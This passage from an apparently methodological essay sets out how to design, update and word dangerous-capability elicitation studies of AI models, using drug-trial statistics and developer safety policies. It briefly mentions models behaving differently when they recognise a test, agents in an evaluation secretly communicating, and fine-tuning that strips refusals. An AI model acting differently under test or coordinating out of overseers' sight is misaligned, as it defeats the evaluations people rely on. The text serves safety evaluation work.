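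For a ceiling claim, the evaluator compares the pair's score with the danger threshold and doesn't need to estimate the interaction. That score is 60%, with a standard error of only 4.9 points.

A strong interaction also makes a method's average effect depend on which other methods were in use. In the table, the toolset adds 10 points with one prompt and 30 with the other, for an average of 20. An evaluator who reports that average should name the other methods. Interactions can also be negative, particularly near the top of the scale. If two methods each raise the success rate from 70% to 90%, together they can't raise it to 110%.

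### Choosing which combinations to run

The number of cells doubles with every method that the evaluator can switch on or off. Six methods give 2⁶ = 64 cells. At $2,000 per cell for a full held-out run, the hacking study would cost $128,000, but its whole budget is $12,000.

Grouping the methods into domains reduces the number of possible setups. If the six methods are two prompts, two scaffolds, a toolset and a fine-tuned version of the model, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 setups, counting the standard option in each domain.

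Statisticians also use fractional designs, which run a balanced selection of the cells. With six methods that can all run together, the evaluator could run only the 32 cells in which an even number of methods is switched on. These cells are enough to estimate each method's average effect and the interaction between each pair, if no effect depends on a combination of four or more methods. This design suits an evaluator who wants to understand the methods, but 32 cells are still too many for most budgets.

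An evaluator looking for the highest score can be more selective. One attempt at each of the 40 development tasks costs $400 per cell, and a reasonable order is:

1. Run all the compatible methods together.
2. Remove one method at a time from that full combination.
3. Run the pairs in which one method removes an obstacle to the other.

If all six methods are compatible, the first two steps take seven cells and cost $2,800. Adding three well-chosen pairs brings the total to $4,000. At this size, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 9 points, so the evaluator should act only on large differences. If removing the toolset lowers the score by 30 points, the toolset matters, but a 5-point change is not a reason to keep or discard a method.

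Using every method together doesn't always give the best results. Planning, note-taking and answer-checking all draw on the same token budget, and long instructions may worsen the performance of a model that would do well without them. Removing one method at a time can reveal large conflicts like these.

Transcripts are the best guide to which pairs of methods are worth testing. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, a web browser could help the model answer questions about biological threats only after fine-tuning had stopped it from refusing them.

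The evaluator then tests the best one or two combinations on the held-out tasks as new methods, each with its own frozen specification. They count towards the family-wise error rate like any other arm. A ceiling claim should also list the combinations tested, since a reader may otherwise assume that testing six methods covered all 64 cells.

### Methods that fail alone

In the two-by-two example, each method tested alone raises the score by 10 points with a standard error of 6.1, so neither would pass at the 2.5% level. An evaluator who dropped both for that reason would report a highest score of 30%, even though the model succeeds 60% of the time when the methods are used together.

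We can check this worry against STAMPEDE, where one of the two celecoxib arms also included zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone. Mason and colleagues found a hazard ratio for death of 0.86 for the combination (95% interval 0.70 to 1.05). Among men whose cancer had already spread, it was 0.78 (0.62 to 0.98). These results could suggest that the trial closed a useful combination because celecoxib failed alone.

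The data give little support to that reading. When the two drugs' effects were analyzed separately, the hazard ratio was 0.97 for celecoxib and 0.89 for zoledronic acid. Hazard ratios multiply when treatments act independently, and 0.97 × 0.89 is 0.86, so the combination did about as well as the separate effects would predict. A formal test found no evidence of an interaction, although such tests easily miss moderate ones. Mason and colleagues could investigate this only because the trial kept following patients after it closed the arms.

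Veliparib and carboplatin illustrate the opposite mistake, which is giving one ingredient undeserved credit when a combination succeeds. I-SPY 2 tested the two drugs only together, but BrighTNess, a later trial of 634 patients with triple-negative cancer, also tested carboplatin alone. *Matched cohort study of germline BRCA mutation carriers* gives BrighTNess's response rates as 53% with both drugs, 58% with carboplatin alone and 31% with neither. Carboplatin appears to have produced the whole benefit. An evaluator making a ceiling claim could report a combination's score without knowing which method produced it, but would want to know before using both methods in the next study.

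A cheap safeguard is to test every method once in combination with others before dropping it. When a method misses a hurdle on its own, the evaluator adds it to the best combination so far and reruns the 40 development tasks, which costs $400. If the score doesn't rise noticeably, the evaluator drops the method but keeps its frozen code and results.

A closed method is worth another trial if the reason it failed no longer applies. Suppose the evaluator closed a planning scaffold because the model wrote good plans but didn't retain them. If the note-taking scaffold is added two weeks later, the two are worth piloting together. Finding that a bug caused the poor results is an equally good reason to retry a method. A new model may also be a good reason, since a method's effect can change from one model to another. Narrowly missing the hurdle is a poor reason, because a useless method would eventually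 pass if it were retried enough times.

The readmitted method is subject to the same rules as any new arm. If it returns as part of a pair, the evaluator should also rerun the partner alone. In the planning example, if the pair scores 55% and note-taking alone scores 54%, the one-point difference is no reason to keep the planner.

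## What carries over when the model changes, and when to restart

A planning scaffold may help one model but not its successor, or the reverse. When the developer releases a new model, an evaluator who has spent weeks comparing methods therefore has to decide how far the results still apply.

Platform trials seldom face this decision, because diseases and the effects of drugs usually change slowly. STAMPEDE took 18 months to go from the idea of testing abiraterone to the first patient, and prostate cancer changed little in that time. AI models change far more often. If a developer released a new model every two months, it would release nine in the same period.

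Frequent releases could just be small updates, but underlying progress may also speed up. If a developer's models began to improve twice as fast, a six-month-old result would be about as outdated as a year-old result is now.

### The trial assumptions that fail

A new model threatens the assumption that a treatment's effect stays constant. Bofill Roig and colleagues write it as

Δ(a, s) = Δ(a, s′)

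where Δ(a, s) is the effect of treatment a in period s, and s′ is any other period. A trial relies on this if it reports a drug's average effect over a stretch of time that began before the drug joined. Nobody could have received the drug in those early months, so no data from the trial can confirm that it would have worked equally well then. Bofill Roig and colleagues advise reporting effects only for periods when the drug was available.

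An evaluator makes the same kind of leap by assuming that a scaffold will add as much to a new model as it did to the old one. The evaluator can test this assumption by running the old scaffold on the new model and, while the old snapshot is still available, a new scaffold on the old model, which trial researchers can't do because they can't go back and give a new drug to the patients of 2006.

Developers can also train a new model to do what a scaffold used to make models do. This breaks a different assumption, that control patients don't get the drug. For example, telling a reasoning model to think step by step now adds little. If a new model starts keeping its own notes, the measured effect of a note-taking scaffold will also shrink, even though notes are just as useful. The evaluator can see the model's note-taking in the baseline transcripts. The smaller effect doesn't weaken a ceiling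 claim, because the baseline score already includes the benefit.

The study assumes that the outcome means the same thing throughout, and leaked tasks undermine that assumption. If solutions to the hacking tasks appear online, a model trained afterwards may have memorized them, and its score would then no longer measure the same ability as the old model's. The evaluator can check for this by running both models on a few fresh tasks of the same kind. If the new model leads by 20 points on the original tasks but by only 5 on the fresh ones, the evaluator should suspect a leak.

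Tasks can also become too easy to show much gain from a scaffold. Suppose a scaffold always multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by 1.9. It raises a success rate of 30% to 45%, a gain of 15 points, but it raises 80% only to 88% and 95% only to 97%. A drug trial would have the same problem if nearly all its control patients began to recover without the drug.

Patients in a trial are supposed to respond to a drug much as they would outside it, but a model that recognises a test may perform differently than it would in real conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, the company would respond to such a difference by looking for an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A scaffold can make the problem worse if its instructions mention a flag to capture or a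 score, since a newer model may more readily infer from them that it is being tested. The scaffold would then seem to have lost its effect only because it revealed the test.

Trials also generally assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, but in August 2026 METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had been communicating with each other.

### Whether a scaffold's gain survives a new model

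The clearest evidence comes from CORE-Bench, where Claude Code scored nine points below the standard scaffold with Claude Opus 4.1 but 36 points above it with the newer Opus 4.5. A team relying on the older comparison would have expected Claude Code to lower Opus 4.5's score.

This is a method-by-model interaction, and its size is the difference between the two gains, here 20 of the 45 tasks, or 44 percentage points. If we treat the four runs as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 17 to 72 points, so the exact size is very uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

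Step-by-step prompting did lose its value, but it is unclear whether scaffolds generally help newer models less. In Starace's comparison of three scaffolds, the choice mattered little for GPT-5.5 and a good deal for Claude Opus 4.7, but these aren't successive versions of one model, so the results can't show a trend over time. METR found that commercial scaffolds barely helped Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but did not report whether they had helped earlier models more.

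Some gains probably grow when the model changes. AISI found that fixed budgets underestimate newer models the most, which suggests that these models make better use of extra tokens. A scaffold may also help more if the developer has trained the new model to use it. An evaluator therefore can't just reduce old gains by a standard amount, and has to measure them again.

### How large an overlap run has to be

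An overlap run tests the old and new versions of something side by side, over the same days and on the same tasks. Suppose a scaffold raised the old model's success rate from 30% to 45%. The new model scores 50% without it, so adding the old 15-point gain predicts 65%. Multiplying the odds instead predicts 66%, almost the same. But in a small overlap run, the new model scores only 52% with the scaffold:

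| | Baseline | With scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| **New model** | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

The gain appears to have shrunk by 13 points. Whether the evaluator should believe this depends on the number of tasks. As in the hacking study, suppose scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points and the two methods' scores on a given model have a correlation of 0.7. The gain then varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the scaffold's gains on the two models are unrelated from task to task, the standard error of the difference between them is

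√2 × 27 / √n ≈ 38 / √n

where n is the number of tasks. With five attempts at each task in all four cells, and $10 per attempt, the overlap run would work out as follows:

| Tasks | 95% interval for the change in the gain | Chance of detecting a true 13-point loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −37 to +11 points | 19% | $2,000 |
| 20 | −30 to +4 | 33% | $4,000 |
| 40 | −25 to −1 | 57% | $8,000 |
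| 70 | −22 to −4 | 81% | $14,000 |

An evaluator can't distinguish 52% from the predicted 65% with 10 or 20 tasks. Forty tasks are just enough if the observed loss is 13 points, but the evaluator would still miss a true loss of that size more than 40% of the time. If tasks that benefit from the scaffold on one model also tend to benefit on the other, the evaluator needs fewer tasks.

Reusing the old model's original results would save half the money, but would probably exaggerate how much of a scaffold's gain is lost on the new model. The evaluator chose the scaffold because it did well on the old model, so the winner's curse inflates the old gain. Running the old model again removes at least the luck in the attempts. Development tasks are also a poor choice for an overlap run, because tuning the scaffold on them with the old model inflates the old gain too.

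A ceiling claim about the new model depends only on that model's score with each method, so the evaluator doesn't need to know why the gain changed. In the hacking study, a score of 52% on 40 tasks passes the test against a 65% threshold, since the cut-off is about 54%. This takes one cell per method, or $2,000, instead of four cells. The larger overlap run is worthwhile if the evaluator needs to know whether gains carry over, for example to decide whether to rerun ten old methods or only a few.

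### Extending, overlapping or restarting

The choice depends on three things staying the same, namely the model snapshot, the tasks and the scoring:

| What has changed | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Someone publishes a new scaffold | **Extend** the study and add the scaffold as a new arm |
| The model, but the old snapshot still runs | The developer releases a successor | **Overlap**: run both models on the same tasks |
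| The tasks, but the old versions still run | A software update forces changes to ten tasks | **Overlap**: run one model on both versions |
| The scoring, but the transcripts survive | A better automated grader comes out | **Overlap**: mark the same transcripts with both graders |
| The model, and the old snapshot is gone | The developer has withdrawn it | **Restart** with the new model |
| The meaning of the score | The solutions leak, or the baseline nears 100% | **Restart** with new tasks |

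If two things change at once, a single overlap run can't separate their effects. The evaluator can introduce the changes one at a time, with an overlap run for each, but restarting will often take fewer resources.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for trials of software that flags high-risk patients so that doctors can offer them extra care. When the software is updated, the new trial reuses the old trial's results for patients whom both versions flag, and recruits in full only those whom the new version alone flags. In one example, 46.6% of the mammograms that a newer model ranked in its riskiest 5% were also in the riskiest 5% for an older model. In a simulated series of screening trials, the design cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million.

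The design works because the software affects a patient only through the doctor's decision. If both versions flag the same patient, and doctors follow the advice, the care is identical. In an elicitation study, by contrast, the evaluator cannot tell from the old model's success at a task whether the new model would succeed, and has to run the new model to find out.

The conditions for reuse carry over. Nercessian and colleagues require the old and new trials to have similar patients, the same definition of the outcome, similar treatment once the software has flagged someone, and the same way of measuring the software's inputs. For an elicitation study, the equivalents are the same tasks, scoring, frozen methods, and tools and settings. If any of these differs, the evaluator should either use an overlap run to check that the difference doesn't matter or stop comparing the results.

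An overlap run that finds no clear change does not justify merging two models' results. With 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the evaluator could easily miss a loss of 8 points. The evaluator also cannot transfer a ceiling claim from the old model to the new one, because the claim depends on the new model failing under each method. The evaluator can still use the overlap run to choose which methods to test first.

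After a restart, the evaluator keeps the master protocol, the frozen code of every method and any held-out tasks that have not leaked. The evaluator still has to test the new model with the baseline and with each method that the ceiling claim will cover. In the hacking study, with $6,000 to spend, the evaluator could start with the baseline, the note-taking scaffold and the planning scaffold. Planning scored lower on the old model, but a new model may be better at following its own plans.

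When a new model is released, the evaluator should finish studying the old one if it will remain in use, because its users can still misuse it. If the developer will withdraw the old model before the report comes out, the remaining money is better spent on its successor.

### What current policies count as a reason to test again

AI developers and regulators have their own rules about when to repeat a risk assessment. Three triggers matter for an elicitation study: a new elicitation method, the end of a fixed period, and a jump in the model's capability.

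| Text | New elicitation method | Time interval | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), July version | Not named | Risk report every 3–6 months | Yes |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), April version | Not named | No fixed interval | Yes |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 version | Yes, "as needed" | No fixed interval | Yes |
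| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not named as a trigger | Decision every 6 months | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Indirectly | At least every 6 months, with exceptions | Yes |

Anthropic covers all its publicly available models in each risk report. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it considers another full assessment if the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe.

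OpenAI comes closest to the reasoning behind an open study. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may achieve, monitors new techniques, and reassesses its evaluations when it thinks this is necessary. But it sets no deadline and does not specify how large an improvement would require a new test.

OpenAI wrote its newer governance framework partly to meet the EU's rules. These include a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code's safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, must update their report on a model if something materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, access to more tools, more computation when the model runs, and developments that materially improve evaluation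 methods. A strong new scaffold would probably qualify under one of these, although the list doesn't mention scaffolds or elicitation.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception is a model whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. A developer could argue that an outsider's scaffold changes none of these, since the model is the same, but the duty to update a case that no longer holds would still apply. OpenAI describes its obligation a little more loosely. It will decide every six months whether to update, and will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. Its examples of reasons for an earlier update do not include improvements in evaluation methods.

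These rules would lead to different responses to a result like the one on CORE-Bench. Suppose a developer had reported 42% on a benchmark of dangerous capabilities, and a month later an outsider reached 78% with the same model and a different scaffold. Under the EU code, the developer would probably have to update its report. OpenAI's monitoring should find the result, and the company would then decide whether to reassess. Anthropic could take account of it in its next regular report, up to six months after the last. Google's rule for later versions would not apply because the model had not changed, but Google does review outside evaluations where it considers this appropriate.

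Policies from other companies probably leave similar gaps. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found nine policies that address how often to evaluate models and seven that address elicitation. Even a policy that addresses both may not require another evaluation when a new elicitation method appears.

The AI Security Institute, a government tester, gives a more explicit list. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, suggests testing again after outside advances such as new agent frameworks or elicitation methods. The institute also describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, and worrying or surprising results lead to a deeper round of one to two weeks and then to expert work lasting several weeks. An evaluator could treat a promising scaffold the same way, starting with a pilot and doing a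 full held-out run only if the pilot goes well.

Event-based triggers work only if somebody notices the event. When the EU code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. An evaluation team should assign one person to watch for new methods, even after the study closes.

A fixed interval needs less attention, but a short one can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy history that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and used the extra time to improve elicitation. Some of the evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If progress speeds up, shorter intervals may become necessary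 again. An evaluator can partly avoid this conflict between frequency and quality by checking for new methods every month and running full tests only when there is something worth testing.

### How to word a result that expires

A statement such as "the model can't carry out advanced cyberattacks" has no date and no conditions, so nobody can tell when it stops being reliable. For the hacking study, the evaluator could write:

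> From 2 to 27 November 2026, the team tested model snapshot M1 on 40 held-out hacking tasks, using a simple baseline, repeated attempts, a planning scaffold and a note-taking scaffold. Each method had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The note-taking scaffold had the highest success rate, at 50% (95% interval 39% to 61%), and every method scored significantly below the danger threshold of 65%. The team did not test fine-tuning or combinations of methods, and did not test multi-agent debate on the held-out tasks. This result supports a ceiling claim until 27 December 2026. The claim lapses earlier if the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools, if users can use more than 50 million tokens per attempt, if the held-out tasks leak, or if a new method beats the note-taking scaffold by at least 4 points on similar tasks.

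The trigger is 4 points because the best method scored 50% and the cut-off was about 54%, so a slightly better method could prevent the evaluator from making the claim. If the best score had been 20%, the evaluator could safely ignore a 4-point improvement and set the trigger at perhaps 25 points.

The statement should include the token limit because a higher limit can raise the score without any new method. It should also list the untested methods, since a reader concerned about well-funded attackers will want to know that nobody tried fine-tuning. In a real report, the names of methods should include version numbers, and "new tools" should refer to a list of the tools the model had.

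An evaluator can base the expiry date on how often new methods bring large gains. Suppose two serious new methods come out each month, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of bringing a large gain. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9² = 19% after one month and 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% after three. An evaluator willing to accept a risk of about 20% would set the date one month ahead.

The evaluator must do a check by the expiry date but need not run a full new study. If no promising method has appeared and nothing else has changed, the evaluator can extend the date and record what the check covered. Similarly, the European Commission's code requires developers to report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would fail. Each update to a report needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed.

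Evidence of success lasts longer than evidence of failure. If snapshot M1 breaks into a computer in a properly run test, it will always be true that M1 could do so with that setup. The evaluator needs to set an expiry date only for the claim that M1 cannot do better.

### Whether a safety margin can replace further testing

A developer might reply that repeated testing is unnecessary if the model scores far enough below the danger threshold, because the gap would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Existing policies partly reflect this argument. The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. Google sets "alert thresholds" designed to warn it if a model might reach a critical level of capability before the next assessment. It may test more often or move these thresholds if progress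 is too fast for its safety buffer.

A margin protects against a new method from the day the method appears, even if nobody at the company has heard of it. It also covers methods that attackers keep secret, which monitoring would not find.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. In the hacking study, the best score was 50%, 15 points below the threshold. An 8-point gain, like the largest in the coding-scaffold study, would leave the score below the threshold, but a 36-point gain, like the one on CORE-Bench, would raise it to 86%. To stay below the threshold after a 36-point gain, the best score would have to start below 29%. A developer who required that margin would treat as dangerous many models that never come close to the threshold.

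Anthropic described this problem in October 2024, when it reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold scaling buffer mentioned in its earlier policy. It could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

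The EU code suggests using the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one source of evidence. An evaluator could keep old snapshots and retest them a year later with the best new methods. Suppose the best scores in ten closed studies later rose by 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 36 points. A margin of 12 points would have been enough in nine of the ten. If the next study resembles these, its score has a one in eleven chance of rising by more than 36 points. The record would be less useful if methods had begun to improve faster, because the older studies would then understate future gains.

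The necessary margin also depends on how good the original elicitation was, which evaluators can't judge from the score alone. A margin that is ample after testing several quite different methods may be far too small after testing a single scaffold, so money is better spent on testing another kind of method than on debating the size of the margin.

For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the margin only has to last until the next check. If the model then exceeds the claimed ceiling under a new method, the developer can restrict access, add safeguards or withdraw the model. If there is no time to test the method properly, the developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI reports doing this when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new level.

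A developer cannot recall weights once anyone can download them, so an expiry date on the result gives no protection. The margin would have to cover every method people invent while copies remain in use. No record of past gains can justify a figure for that margin, so the developer has to find the strongest methods it can before release, including fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.
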